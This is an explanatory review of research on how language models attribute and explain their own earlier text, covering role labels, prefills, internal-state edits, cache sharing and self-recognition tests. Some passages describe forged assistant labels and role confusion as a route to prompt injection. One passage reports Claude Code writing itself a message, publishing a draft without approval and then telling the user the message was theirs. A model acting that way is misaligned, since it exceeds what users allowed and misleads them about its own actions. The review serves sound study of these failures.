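# How well language models recognize, attribute and explain their own earlier outputs

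## What a model has to go on when it looks back at its own text

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models, and each of their replies is a continuation of the written record of the conversation so far. People often ask these assistants about their own earlier output: whether a certain paragraph is theirs, why they preferred one answer to another, or why an agent (a model that operates software on a user's behalf) deleted a file. Developers debug with the explanations, and users read them as grounds for trusting an answer. Both uses, as Eftekharizadeh (2026) argues in *What Would Falsify It?*, presuppose some causal link between the explanation and the computation that produced the answer. Authorship has a security side as well. A model that confuses the sources of the text in front of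 it can obey an instruction hidden in a document as though its user had given it, a danger that Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*

How well a model can answer such questions depends on what information about the earlier episode it can still access.

### How a reply comes about

Language models handle text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Their predictions rest on the weights, a very large set of numbers that training fixes and that are the same in every copy of the model and every conversation. Given a sequence of tokens, the program runs it through many layers of arithmetic and arrives at a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

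p(w) = exp(z_w / T) / Σ_v exp(z_v / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature. A low value concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high value spreads it out. The program draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the procedure on the longer text.

Chance therefore plays a part in most replies. Suppose a model, asked to think of an interesting food, gives "miso" a probability of 40 percent and "kimchi" 35 percent, and happens to pick miso. There is a reason both were likely, but nothing in the model accounts for this run producing miso rather than kimchi, so any explanation that gives a reason for that is made up. Callers could once remove the chance by setting the temperature to zero, but recent Claude models reject any setting other than the default, according to the *Thinking* page of Anthropic's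 developer documentation.

A model's context is all the text it receives at one moment, including its own earlier replies. Li and colleagues compare it to a short-term memory buffer that keeps every turn word for word and that the model reads again at every step. The context is the only record of the conversation that the model has. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the service through which programs reach Claude is stateless by default, so the caller sends the full conversation history with each request. Anthropic is testing an option in which its servers rather than the caller keep the conversation between requests, but a stored conversation expires five minutes after its last use. The model itself carries nothing from one conversation to the next, and products that seem to remember a user typically save some text and insert it into a later context. A fresh instance is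 a new run of the same model that did not produce the text it is shown.

As a language model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called an internal state, for each token at each layer. In nearly all chat models, the state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so adding a question at the end doesn't change any earlier state. Serving software therefore saves time by caching the states. If the software discards the cache, the model can recompute the same states from the text, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

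### Role markers, prefills and on-policy text

A model receives a conversation as one long string of tokens. The chat software inserts role markers, which users do not see, to divide the string among the speakers. OpenAI documents five roles for its open-weight gpt-oss models, in order of priority when instructions conflict: system, developer, user, assistant and tool (for results returned by software). Any text labeled assistant is an assistant turn, even if the model did not write it.

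The assistant label marks a position in the conversation, so the model may not have written the text under it. Anthropic lets API callers write earlier assistant messages themselves. A conversation can also switch models partway through, for instance when a second model takes over after the first has refused a request. The first model's replies then appear under the assistant label in the second model's context.

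A prefill is text that someone other than the model has placed in an assistant turn. Anthropic uses the word only for an assistant message that the caller puts at the end of a request for the model to continue. For example, a caller who wants only the letter of a multiple-choice answer can end the request with "The answer is (". Claude models up to version 4.5 accept this, but later ones return an error. The restriction applies only to the final message, so a caller can still write text into earlier assistant turns.

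Researchers have borrowed another pair of terms from reinforcement learning, where a policy is an agent's rule for choosing its next action. On-policy text is text that the model itself generated in the present setting, and off-policy text is all other text, including what the same model generated in a different setting. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) asked a model to describe haggis, then used the first few words of its reply as a prefill after a request to think of a food. The words were off-policy there because the model had not generated them in response to that request. An agent's context usually alternates between the two kinds of text, with the model's own messages between web pages, files and tool results.

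### Four sources of information

Role markers are the simplest clue to authorship, because a model can attribute a passage by its label without using anything in the passage. Li and colleagues isolate this clue by placing identical text in an assistant, a user and a system message, so that only the label differs. They do not require the model to have written the text, reasoning that a deployed model's only record of what it wrote is its context, so it works with the source that the conversation assigns. A model that relies on the label will misattribute text whenever the label is wrong, as with a prefill, where someone else writes part of the assistant's message.

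The text itself is a second source of evidence. Its vocabulary, formatting, length, typical mistakes and any stated reasons are all clues to who wrote it and why, and anyone else with the transcript can use them too.

A model's internal states from the earlier context can contain information that the text does not. Asvin G. and Lindsey sampled fifty replies to each of eight open-ended requests, such as one for a food, from a chat-trained model and from its base version. For every request, the chat-trained model's replies concentrated far more on a single topic, and the researchers conclude that it settles on a topic before it writes the first token. This concentration might only reflect narrow habits. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which they overwrote the cached states for the tokens of the user's request and left the reply unchanged. This changed the model's later judgment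 of whether its reply had begun with a prefill.

The remaining source is the model's dispositions, meaning what its weights incline it to do in any context. A model could in principle use them to judge that a paragraph resembles what it would have written, or that miso is a food it tends to name. Any copy with the same weights has the same dispositions, but they contain no record of a particular episode. So the model could infer that miso was a likely answer, but could not confirm from its dispositions that it gave that answer last Tuesday.

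Experiments are needed to show which of these a model uses. Asvin G. and Lindsey leave open how a model tells on-policy from off-policy text. They suggest that it may rely on stylistic features, the traits of its default character or a comparison with stored intentions, and they suspect a mixture.

### One exchange in three situations

In the food example, a user asks a model to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. The model replies with a paragraph on miso, and someone then asks why it chose miso.

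If the user asks in the same conversation, the question joins the end of the context. The assistant label is present and correct, the text is complete, and the states from the first request are in the cache or easy to recompute. The model has all four sources available, but it need not use them. The explanation is post hoc, and Eftekharizadeh stresses that it comes from a separate computation, which is not guaranteed to involve whatever drove the original choice. A model could build a plausible story about fermentation from the word "miso" alone.

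Suppose someone saves the whole record and sends it a week later to a new run of the same model, with the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start), the same role markers and the question at the end. A stateless service receives the full history with every request, so an exact replay is the same operation as an ordinary next turn. The new run recomputes nearly the same internal states, including those from just before the first word of the reply. The mechanism therefore gives no reason to think that the original run would remember its choice while the new one would have to reconstruct it.

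When someone pastes the exchange into a user message and asks a fresh instance why the assistant in it chose miso, the whole transcript falls under the user label, and a word like "Assistant" inside it is ordinary text. The fresh instance computes its own states as it reads the quoted words. These differ from the original states because the words follow a different opening, and the question also affects them if it comes before the transcript. The instance has only as much of the original text as the person quoted, and it has the same dispositions if the model hasn't changed.

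| Source | Same conversation | Exact replay to a new run | Transcript quoted to a fresh instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role marker | Present | Present | Lost; everything is in a user turn |
| Text itself | Complete, unless software trims the history | Complete | Whatever the person quotes |
| Internal states over the earlier context | Cached or recomputed | Recomputed, nearly identical | New states from a different context |
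| Dispositions in the weights | Present | Present | Present, if the model is the same |
| Hidden reasoning (part of the text) | Depends on the model | Only if the caller returns it and the model keeps it | Usually missing |

Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply, and the companies hide most of it. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide from the time of GPT-5.5, callers cannot see the reasoning tokens, and the service discards them between the steps of a conversation but carries over the inputs and replies. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* similarly tells developers to drop the earlier reasoning once the model has given its final answer, and to keep it only while a tool call is in progress. Anthropic's Claude Opus models from version 4.5 on, and most other recent Claude models, keep the reasoning from all earlier turns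 in the context, whereas older Claude models keep only the reasoning from the turn in progress.

When a service drops the model's reasoning from the context, the model no longer exactly replays its earlier computation, even within the same conversation. It wrote its paragraph on miso with several hundred tokens of reasoning in its context, but at the next turn it reads the paragraph without them, so its internal states over the same words differ. The model still nominally has all four sources, but the third has changed.

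Saved transcripts have a related gap, because Anthropic never returns Claude's raw reasoning. The caller gets at most a summary written by a different model and an encrypted copy of the original to send back with the next request. If someone pastes the visible record, including the summary, into a new conversation, the new instance therefore sees some text that its own weights did not produce. On the newest models, the service also checks that nothing before a block of reasoning has changed. Anthropic's *preserved thinking* lists the system prompt, the set of tools and every earlier message among the things that must stay the same. If any of them changes, the service rejects the request or, if the caller prefers, drops the affected reasoning. An Anthropic help page explains that when reasoning is dropped, the conversation continues but the model does not see those blocks.

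During a long session, a model can lose its earlier turns and be left with only a summary, without the user noticing. For developers who shorten a long history themselves, Anthropic recommends condensing the session into a single message and starting the next request from that summary, with no earlier turns. A user who then asks an agent why it deleted a file an hour ago may believe it can still see that part of the session, but the model has only a short account in a user message, which gives it less information than a quoted transcript would.

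### Privileged access and the outside reader

Privileged access is information about a model that the model can use and an outside observer with the same evidence cannot. The term comes from the philosophy of mind, where it means a way of knowing one's own mental states that differs from how others know them (*In-Context Neurofeedback*, 2026).

An outside reader is another model or a person, given the same transcript and question as the original model. If the outside reader answers as well as the original model does, the original model's answer is not evidence of privileged access, however accurate it is.

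Researchers disagree about whether self-knowledge in a model requires it to do better than an outside observer. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) counts a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped to cause the report. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a stricter standard, requiring the model to do better than another model that receives the same prompt and generated text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also prefers to compare the model with a third party, which has no special knowledge of the situation and no more computation available than the model. It objects that looser definitions include a model that merely reads its own transcript and draws conclusions any other reader could draw. The stricter standard is more useful for questions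 about earlier output, because the transcript is nearly always available to read.

A fair comparison between a model's explanation of its own output and an outsider's explanation must give both the same evidence, and hidden reasoning makes that easy to get wrong. A Claude model whose earlier reasoning is still in its context may explain a choice better than an outsider who has seen only the reply, because it has more text to read, so the outsider needs that text too.

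A quoted transcript gives the cleanest comparison between a fresh instance of the model and an outside reader. Both get the same words under the same user label, and neither has the original internal states. Anything extra the fresh instance has to go on must come from its weights, either as dispositions or because the same weights, when they process the words again, compute something close to what they computed when the text was generated. This might give the fresh instance a real advantage, or one too small to matter against a more capable outside reader.

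Tests of privileged access have so far given mixed results (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). The question about earlier output has two parts. The first is which of the four sources a model draws on when it recognizes, judges or explains its own text. The second is whether a fresh instance explaining a transcript knows anything about the episode that a capable outside reader of the transcript does not.

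## How a model tracks who said what in a conversation

Li and colleagues tested role markers by changing only the label on a message. They used 150 short descriptions of neutral things, such as a ledger page with three entries. The descriptions contain no "I", "you" or instructions, so nothing in the wording suggests that the model wrote them. A user question followed each description. The researchers tested 25 open-weight chat models (models whose weights anyone can download and inspect) from 14 developers.

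### The trace of the label inside the model

At each layer, Li and colleagues measured the distance D between the internal states of the same text under two different labels. With A, U and S for assistant, user and system, they computed

R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS) / 2)

An R_A near 1 means that the user, system and assistant versions are about equally far apart. A value well below 1 means that the user and system versions are close together and the assistant version is farther from both. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the words "assistant", "user" and "system" start out almost equally far apart (R_A = 0.98), but after the first layer, R_A for the message text is 0.26.

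Li and colleagues say a model has a self-index if, at some layer past the first third of its depth, the assistant version is the odd one out in at least 80 percent of the test texts. Thirteen of the 25 models have one. In the other twelve, the assistant label does not stand out from the other two labels, even though their training also included conversations with marked assistant turns. Benchmark scores do not predict which models have a self-index, and total size predicts it only weakly. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B lack one despite having the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B, which suggests that training is the cause. Li and colleagues guess that reinforcement learning on agent tasks produces it, since an agent does better if it keeps its own records separate from everything else. They have not compared a model before and after such training.

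They also asked each model who wrote the preceding message: "you", the user or the system. Seven models answered "you" at least ten percentage points more often for assistant-labeled text than for either user- or system-labeled text. All seven have the self-index, and the probability of this would be 0.004 if the two properties were unrelated. Ten points is a low threshold, though. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered "you" for 97 percent of the assistant-labeled messages and none of the others, while LG's EXAONE-4.0.1-32B answered "you" for 17 percent of the assistant-labeled messages and still passed. The position of the message also matters, as Google's Gemma-4-31B failed when the message opened the conversation but passed when it followed a user's request.

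### Swapping the coordinates

To find out whether the models use this trace, Li and colleagues edited it. They ran 75 of the texts under both the assistant and the user label and, at each layer, found the eight directions along which the two sets of states differed most. A state's values along those directions are its index coordinates, eight numbers among thousands. The edit changes only these:

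x ← x + (yB − xB)Bᵀ

Here x is the state at one token, y is the state at the same token when the text carries the other label, and B holds the eight directions. The removal edit gives an assistant-labeled message the coordinates of the same text labeled as a user message, and the installation edit does the reverse. Neither edit changes the words or the role marker.

The table shows the results for six models, one of them in two modes, on the 75 texts not used to find the directions. The last two columns show what percentage of the original gap between the two "you" rates each edit closed. A figure above 100 percent means the edit overshot.

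| Model | "You" for assistant-labeled text | "You" for user-labeled text | Gap closed by removal | Gap closed by installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no written reasoning | 80% | 4% | 100% | 65% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 97% | 0% | 99% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77% | 0% | 99% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99% | 0% | 97% | 52% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 41% | 9% | 130% | 126% |
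| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 24% | 5% | 90% | 103% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38% | 0% | 100% | 9% |

Removal worked in every model, reducing the rate of "you" to 7 percent or less. Installation was less reliable and had little effect in GLM-5.3-Flash. The edited models still reported the last number in the message and multiplied two-digit numbers correctly at least 93 percent of the time, so the edits did not damage them in general. As a control, Li and colleagues swapped the values along eight random directions per layer. This had almost no effect in the Qwen and gpt-oss models, but it closed 36 percent of the gap in MiMo and 21 percent in EXAONE, so the evidence from those two is weaker.

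A model might have a mark of authorship that it uses only to answer questions about who wrote what. Li and colleagues tested this with a number-guessing game in which nobody asks who wrote anything. The system message explains that a setter picks a secret number and a guesser tries to find it, and that a setter still waiting for a guess must reply "Go ahead". In a later message, the writer claims to be the setter. The model should reply "Go ahead" if that message has the assistant label and guess a number if it has the user label. MiMo and EXAONE mostly played the setter whatever the label, so the researchers made no edits in those two models. The other models separated the two cases perfectly.

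Of the 18 edits across these models and prompts, 13 moved the model's role in the predicted direction and five had no effect. Removal made gpt-oss-120b switch from setter to guesser in all 100 games, and installation made it switch the other way in 20. In gpt-oss-20b the shifts ranged from 36 to 72 points, depending on the edit and on which of two system prompts the researchers used. In Qwen3.8-27B, removal had no effect without written reasoning, and installation had no effect with it. The coordinates therefore affect more than one kind of behavior, but they can't be the only thing a model uses to identify its role. The edits left the role marker intact, so a model may read its role from the marker again.

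### A label anyone can write

Li and colleagues describe a model that passes their test as recognizing its own messages, but the researchers supplied those messages. gpt-oss-120b answered "you" for 97 percent of the assistant-labeled texts, which matched the label even though the model had not written them.

The models respond partly to formatting. Qwen3.8-27B's chat software puts an empty reasoning block before earlier assistant messages but not before user messages. When Li and colleagues left that block out, the share of messages for which the model answered "you" without written reasoning fell from 79 to 10 percent, and the self-index remained at only 9 of 64 layers. With reasoning switched on, the model still answered "you" for 63 percent of the messages. In the gpt-oss models, hiding the extra formatting weakened the effect only slightly.

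Whoever assembles the context can write both the role marker and the formatting around it, so they can forge the label. A model that accepts an invented reply as its own may also judge the action described there more leniently than it otherwise would. A model that relied on labels alone would also attribute its own paragraph on miso to the user if the user pasted it back. Following the label is therefore different from recognizing authorship. To notice a forgery, a model would need a clue from the text or from its internal states, like the one that let the model in the haggis experiment judge whether its reply had begun with a prefill.

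In ordinary conversations, the label and the style of a message usually agree, and Li and colleagues' neutral texts removed style as a cue. When the two conflict, style can have more influence than the label. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models still represent text that reads like a user's message as user input even when it is marked as a tool result.

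Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have reported what looks like the same confusion. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer describes asking the agent for the five worst errors in a draft. It listed five, wrote itself a message saying that the errors were intentional and that it should publish, and then published the draft. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied: "Ha, no that was your message!" Young reports on the forum LessWrong that Claude Code, while monitoring training runs unattended, sometimes wrote messages to itself that began with "Human:" and then obeyed them. Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, argues that such errors differ from hallucination. These reports are anecdotes, and users can't see the exact tokens the model received. The model may have followed the message's style over its label, or the software may have given the message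 the wrong label.

### Supplied words and generated words

Identifying who wrote a single message is easy when the question comes right after it. Psychologists use the term reality monitoring for the ability to tell whether a memory came from outside or from one's own imagination. They test it with pairs of words. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave the same kind of test to six versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama models. In half the trials, the model receives both words and copies the second. In the other half, it receives only the first and makes up the second. The model then has to say whether the second word was external or internal.

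In either case the model writes the second word in an assistant turn, so the label on the reply doesn't distinguish the two cases. The model has to check whether the user's message already contained the word.

When the question came right after the word, every model identified all of its own words correctly. Results for supplied words varied:

- Llama 3.3 70B got 94.4 percent right when it did the whole task in one reply, and 100 percent when the steps came in separate turns.
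- Gemma 3 27B made no errors on them in the one-reply format.
- Gemma 3 12B got only 47.9 percent right in the format with separate turns.

Many of the errors began with copying mistakes. In the one-reply format, Gemma 3 12B replaced the supplied word with a different one in 63.2 percent of trials, so the word it then had to judge was partly its own. Copying mistakes don't explain all the errors, because with separate turns the same model copied most words correctly and still misjudged nearly half of those. The perfect scores on self-generated words are also weaker evidence than they seem, since a model that leans toward answering "internal" could get them without recognizing its own words.

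The second experiment delayed the question. The model first worked through ten or twenty pairs, and only then did Ranjan and colleagues ask about the source of each word. Accuracy on the model's own words dropped to 38.5 percent on average, while accuracy on supplied words was 76.3 percent. A bias toward one answer can produce such a gap, so the researchers also computed a measure that separates discrimination from bias:

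d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The measure d′ is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of the model's own words that it calls its own, F is the share of supplied words that it calls its own, and z converts a share into the corresponding point on a normal curve. A model that cannot tell the two kinds of words apart has a d′ of 0, even if it favors one answer. Most of the models scored close to 0, but Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.01 with ten pairs and 1.62 with twenty. One variant of Gemma 3 27B got every one of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 runs, because it attributed nearly everything to the user.

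Telling the models after each answer whether they were right evened out the averages at about 57 percent for both kinds of word, but the effect varied by model. Llama 3.3 70B improved to a d′ of 2.28 with ten pairs, while Gemma 3 12B fell to −0.95, meaning it systematically gave the wrong answer. The models were also about equally confident in their right and wrong answers. In runs that contained both, average confidence differed by 0.001 points on a six-point scale.

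In principle, the models could still read the whole conversation, including its role markers. They were older than most of the models in Li and colleagues' study, though, and the researchers kept their software's default context length, so some of the longer conversations may have lost their earliest turns. Even so, correct labels on every message don't guarantee that a model can trace where a particular word came from.

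### Memory that arrives without a label

Some systems now let one model read another's internal states without exchanging text, by sharing the key-value cache. The cache records each token's position but not which model it belongs to. In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) used this gap to test what happens when a model receives another model's material without a label.

Xu gave two copies of the same model, a receiver and its partner, each a private card about choosing a delivery service. The instruction might be to choose the fastest service on one card and the most reliable on the other. Only the partner's card mentioned a surcharge on Thursdays. Xu then let the receiver read the partner's cache as if it were part of its own, and asked it questions. Xu ran 600 of these episodes on each of two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

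Both receivers gave the surcharge correctly every time, so the information had reached them. But when Xu asked which priority they had been assigned at the start, they named the partner's in 49.3 percent (Qwen) and 49.1 percent (Llama) of answers. They never made this mistake without the link. A model that ignored ownership would make it about half the time, because each priority belonged to the receiver as often as to the partner. The partner's card gave its holder's name, but that didn't help, and neither did rewriting the card in the third person.

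In that setup the partner's cache occupied the same token positions as the receiver's own. When Xu moved it to the positions just in front, the error rate fell to 5.0 percent in Qwen but only to 43.4 percent in Llama. Qwen improved because the receiver gave the partner's priority less weight in every answer, including answers about the partner, and not because it sorted the two memories by owner. When asked for the partner's priority, it was right less often than before the move (12.8 percent against 17.3).

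Signed plain text worked much better. When the partner wrote a short reflection and signed it, the receivers never mistook the partner's priority for their own. Qwen attributed it correctly in 95.2 percent of answers and Llama in 86.6 percent. The comparison with the cache isn't exact, because the message contained less and came after the receiver's card.

Xu also told the receivers that some runs inserted another participant's memory into theirs, and asked whether this was such a run. With the partner's cache counting double, Qwen answered yes 96.1 percent of the time, against 1.1 percent without a link. But it also answered yes 93.9 percent of the time when Xu linked a copy of its own memory, which held nothing foreign. Llama answered yes less often, 39.2 percent of the time for the partner's memory and 30.8 percent for its own. Across both models and both positions, the answers separated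 the partner's memory from the copy with an accuracy score (AUC) of 0.52 to 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing. In these two models, the answers indicated that something had been linked, but hardly whose memory it was. The models are small and the task is artificial, so larger models may do better. Xu advises developers to track the source of a shared cache outside the model.

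## Tests of whether models can pick out their own text

When a text has no authorship label, or the label may be forged, a model has to judge who wrote it by other means. To test this, researchers collect texts that a model wrote earlier, paste one or more of them without labels into a user message in a new conversation, and ask the model which are its own. The model has only the text and its own dispositions to go on. A text counts as the model's own if the same model wrote it in another run.

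### The test designs

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) used two designs that later studies repeat. In the pairwise design, the model sees two summaries of the same news article, one its own and one by another model or a person, and picks the one it wrote. Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. Models often favor an option because of its position, so the researchers asked every question twice, with the order swapped, and averaged the results. In the individual design, the model sees only one summary and answers yes or no to whether it wrote it. The accuracy expected from guessing then depends on the share of summaries the model wrote.

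In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) also asked models to name the author of a text from a list of ten models that included the model being tested. Random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. This test requires a model to recognize its own name in the list as well as its own style in the text.

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, adapted the security questions banks use to check customers' identities. They asked each of ten models to write questions whose answers would help it tell its own reply from another model's. They then put the questions to all ten models in new conversations, without explaining the purpose, and discarded answers in which a model named itself or its maker. Each model then saw a question with two, three or five of the answers, including its own, and was asked to pick its own. Many of the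 questions had no correct answer, such as a request to choose any entity and describe three of its attributes. A model could do well on these if it knew its own tendencies, such as naming miso when asked for a food.

Picking one answer out of five is harder than picking one out of two, so Davidson and colleagues needed a common scale. They assumed that the model gives every answer a score and picks the highest:

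z ~ N(X, 1) for its own answer, z ~ N(0, 1) for any other

N(m, 1) is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation 1, and X measures how well the model recognizes its own text. At X = 0, the model is guessing. At X = 1, it picks its own answer about 76 percent of the time from two options, 63 percent from three and 50 percent from five. For a given number of options, each observed accuracy corresponds to one value of X, which can be converted to an equivalent accuracy for two options.

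In the last design, the model learns from a labeled pair of texts and then sorts a new pair. The design comes from the Situational Awareness Dataset of Laine and colleagues (2024), which has over 12,000 questions on what a model knows about itself and its situation, according to AI Digest's *AIs are becoming more self-aware. Here's why that matters*. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) adapted it in *AwarenessBench*, a benchmark of 15 cognitive skills. In their version, the model continues a text from its first 128 characters, then sees its continuation and the human original labeled as the work of "ENTITY 1" and "ENTITY 2". In half of the questions, the model has to identify which entity it is. In the other half, it sees a new pair and has to identify which entity wrote which text. Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy on both.

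A model can answer the sorting questions without recognizing its own text, because any reader who notices how the two labeled texts differ can look for the same difference in the new pair.

### Chance level and response bias

In a yes-or-no test, a model can score well by never claiming anything. Suppose a researcher shows a model 100 texts, of which it wrote 10. If it answers "not mine" every time, it is right about the other 90 and has an accuracy of 90 percent, although it hasn't told any text from any other. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving the two groups of texts equal weight:

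BA = ½ × (P(yes | own) + P(no | other))

P(yes | own) is the share of a model's own texts that it identifies as its own, and P(no | other) is the share of other texts that it identifies as not its own. A model that always answers "not mine" has shares of 0 and 1, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 50 percent, the same as for a coin flip.

| How the model answers | Own texts claimed (of 10) | Other texts disowned (of 90) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
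|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not mine" | 0 | 90 | 90% | 50% |
| Always "mine" | 10 | 0 | 10% | 50% |
| Flips a coin | 5 | 45 | 50% | 50% |
| Recognizes some of its texts | 6 | 72 | 78% | 70% |

The model in the last row has some ability to recognize its own texts, but its accuracy is twelve points lower than that of the model that always denies having written the text. A tendency to give the same answer regardless of the text is called response bias. The measure d′, from the experiment with supplied and generated words, separates ability from bias in a similar way.

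Pairwise tests avoid this bias because the model must always claim one of the two texts, but they are open to position bias. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the order of the options, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 58 percent and Llama 2 89 percent, averaged over questions about authorship and about quality.

### Early results

Panickssery and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model on summaries of 2,000 news articles from two datasets. When asked to pick their own summary from a pair, all three scored above 50 percent overall, and GPT-4 reached 73.5 percent. The models were best at telling their own summaries from human ones. Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

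In the individual design, only GPT-4 showed any real ability to distinguish its own summaries from others. It also had a strong bias against labeling summaries as its own, and rarely did so even for those it had written. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were biased toward labeling summaries as their own.

GPT-4 told its own summaries from Llama 2's no more easily than from GPT-3.5's, even though Llama 2 was the weakest of the three models. This counts against the possibility that GPT-4, the strongest, might have scored well just by picking the better summary.

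Davidson and colleagues asked each model in a larger panel to pick out its own answer from a set of options, more than 45,000 times. Several models picked their own answers more often than chance at every number of options, while others fell well below 50 percent. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only about 30 percent of the time, so both models usually chose Opus's answer. Across the panel, models roughly agreed on whose answers to pick, and the order resembled public rankings of model ability, with GPT-4 as an exception. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the models picked the best answer, whoever wrote it. The pattern held when they limited answers to 100 or 250 words, and when they asked which answer the model preferred instead of which it had written.

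On some security questions, certain models picked out their own answers with more than 90 percent accuracy. These were often questions that led a model to refuse, or to open or format its answer in an unusual way. No question produced accuracy of at least 70 percent in more than five of the ten models. Models also did no better on questions they had written themselves, so any knowledge they had of their own habits did not help them design a test.

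*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes mixed results on the labeled pairs of Laine and colleagues, with some models clearly above chance. Those tests compared a model's text with human text, the comparison Panickssery and colleagues had found easiest.

### Later results on prose

Bai and colleagues built two collections of 1,000 texts each, one with about 100 words per text and the other with about 500. Each of ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, wrote 100 texts in each collection. The prompts asked for creative writing, technical explanations and opinion essays.

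On the yes-or-no question, average accuracy was 82.1 percent for the short texts and 72.3 percent for the long ones. Both are below the 90 percent that a model gets by always answering no, and Bai and colleagues treat the shortfall as a failure of recognition. The shortfall alone doesn't show failure, because a model with some real ability can also score below 90 percent, as in the last row of the table above. Their stronger evidence is that GPT-5, DeepSeek, Qwen and Grok almost never claimed a text as their own, while GLM 4.5 claimed nearly half of all texts and was wrong about most of those it claimed.

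They also report an F1 score, which combines the share of a model's authorship claims that are right with the share of its own texts that it claims. Every model scored below 30 percent. A model that claimed every text would score 18 percent, so even the best scores indicate little recognition.

When the models had to name the author, they were right about 10 to 11 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. For the 500-word texts, 97.7 percent of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40 percent of the texts. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves. The models' written reasoning often associated polished text with GPT and Claude. In one case GPT-5 ruled out "gpt-5" as an author because it believed that no such model had been released yet. A model can therefore fail this test because of an outdated belief about which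 models exist, however well it can recognize its own writing. Bai and colleagues do not think ignorance explains the whole pattern, because they found that the models generally knew of the main model families and their own.

AwarenessBench has results for 18 models, the newest from August 2025. Total scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100, with Gemini 2.5 Pro first, DeepSeek-R1 second (64.2) and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode third (63.6). An appendix table gives lower totals, with DeepSeek-R1 narrowly ahead of Gemini. Self-recognition makes up one sixteenth of the total, so neither ranking is a good measure of it.

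On most AwarenessBench skills, the models on average covered 22 to 46 percent of the distance from chance to a perfect score. They did much better on only two skills, neither of them self-recognition. If self-recognition falls in that range, the average accuracy is roughly 61 to 73 percent. That would be well above the results of Bai and colleagues, but the two tests differ in almost every way. AwarenessBench shows the model a labeled example first, compares it with a human and includes the sorting questions. Li, Xu and colleagues gave all their human participants a score of 100 percent on self-recognition without testing them, because three people who piloted the task got everything right.

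### Results on code

Code offers a stricter test because researchers can measure its style and remove much of it without changing what a program does. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, had five models (DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) solve short Python problems from three benchmarks, then asked them about authorship using both the individual and pairwise designs.

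In the individual test, a third of the solutions were the model's own, so always answering no would give an accuracy of 66.7 percent. Raw accuracy ranged from 38 to 67 percent. Balanced accuracy was between 49 and 58 percent in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and only two of them, both Grok's, were significantly above chance after correction for the number of tests. Most of the spread in raw accuracy came from response bias:

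- GPT-5 never answered yes in 1,668 trials.
- Claude Haiku answered yes at most 6 percent of the time.
- Grok and Gemini answered yes 58 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the benchmark.

GPT-5 also declined to answer 5 to 10 percent of the questions, usually because it could not know whether it had generated the code. That is a reasonable reply from an instance with no record of the earlier run, but the test counts it as no answer.

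For the pairwise test, Barkhordar and Thapa compared each model with rules that use no model, such as "choose the longer solution" or "choose the one with a docstring" (a short description at the start of a function). GPT-5 picked its own solution over Grok's 81.9 percent of the time, but this may not show recognition, because choosing the longer solution would have been right 97.5 percent of the time, and choosing the one with a docstring 91.8 percent.

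Across 14 pairings of a model with an opponent, accuracy correlated strongly (0.93) with how often the model's own solution was the longer one. Claude Haiku scored 83.9 percent against DeepSeek, whose code is terse, and 31.5 percent against GPT-5. DeepSeek scored around 30 percent against every opponent. Most of the models tended to claim the longer, better-documented solution as their own.

The researchers then normalized the code by removing docstrings, comments and type annotations (notes on what kind of data a variable holds), giving local variables neutral names and standardizing the layout. Normalizing did not change any program's test results. The table shows the pairings they ran on both versions.

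| Model asked | Other author | Accuracy, original code | Own solution longer, original code | Accuracy, normalized code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | 81.9% | 97% | 45.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | 31.5% | 33% | 35.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 50.0% | 53% | 45.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | 30.5% | 6% | 56.5% |

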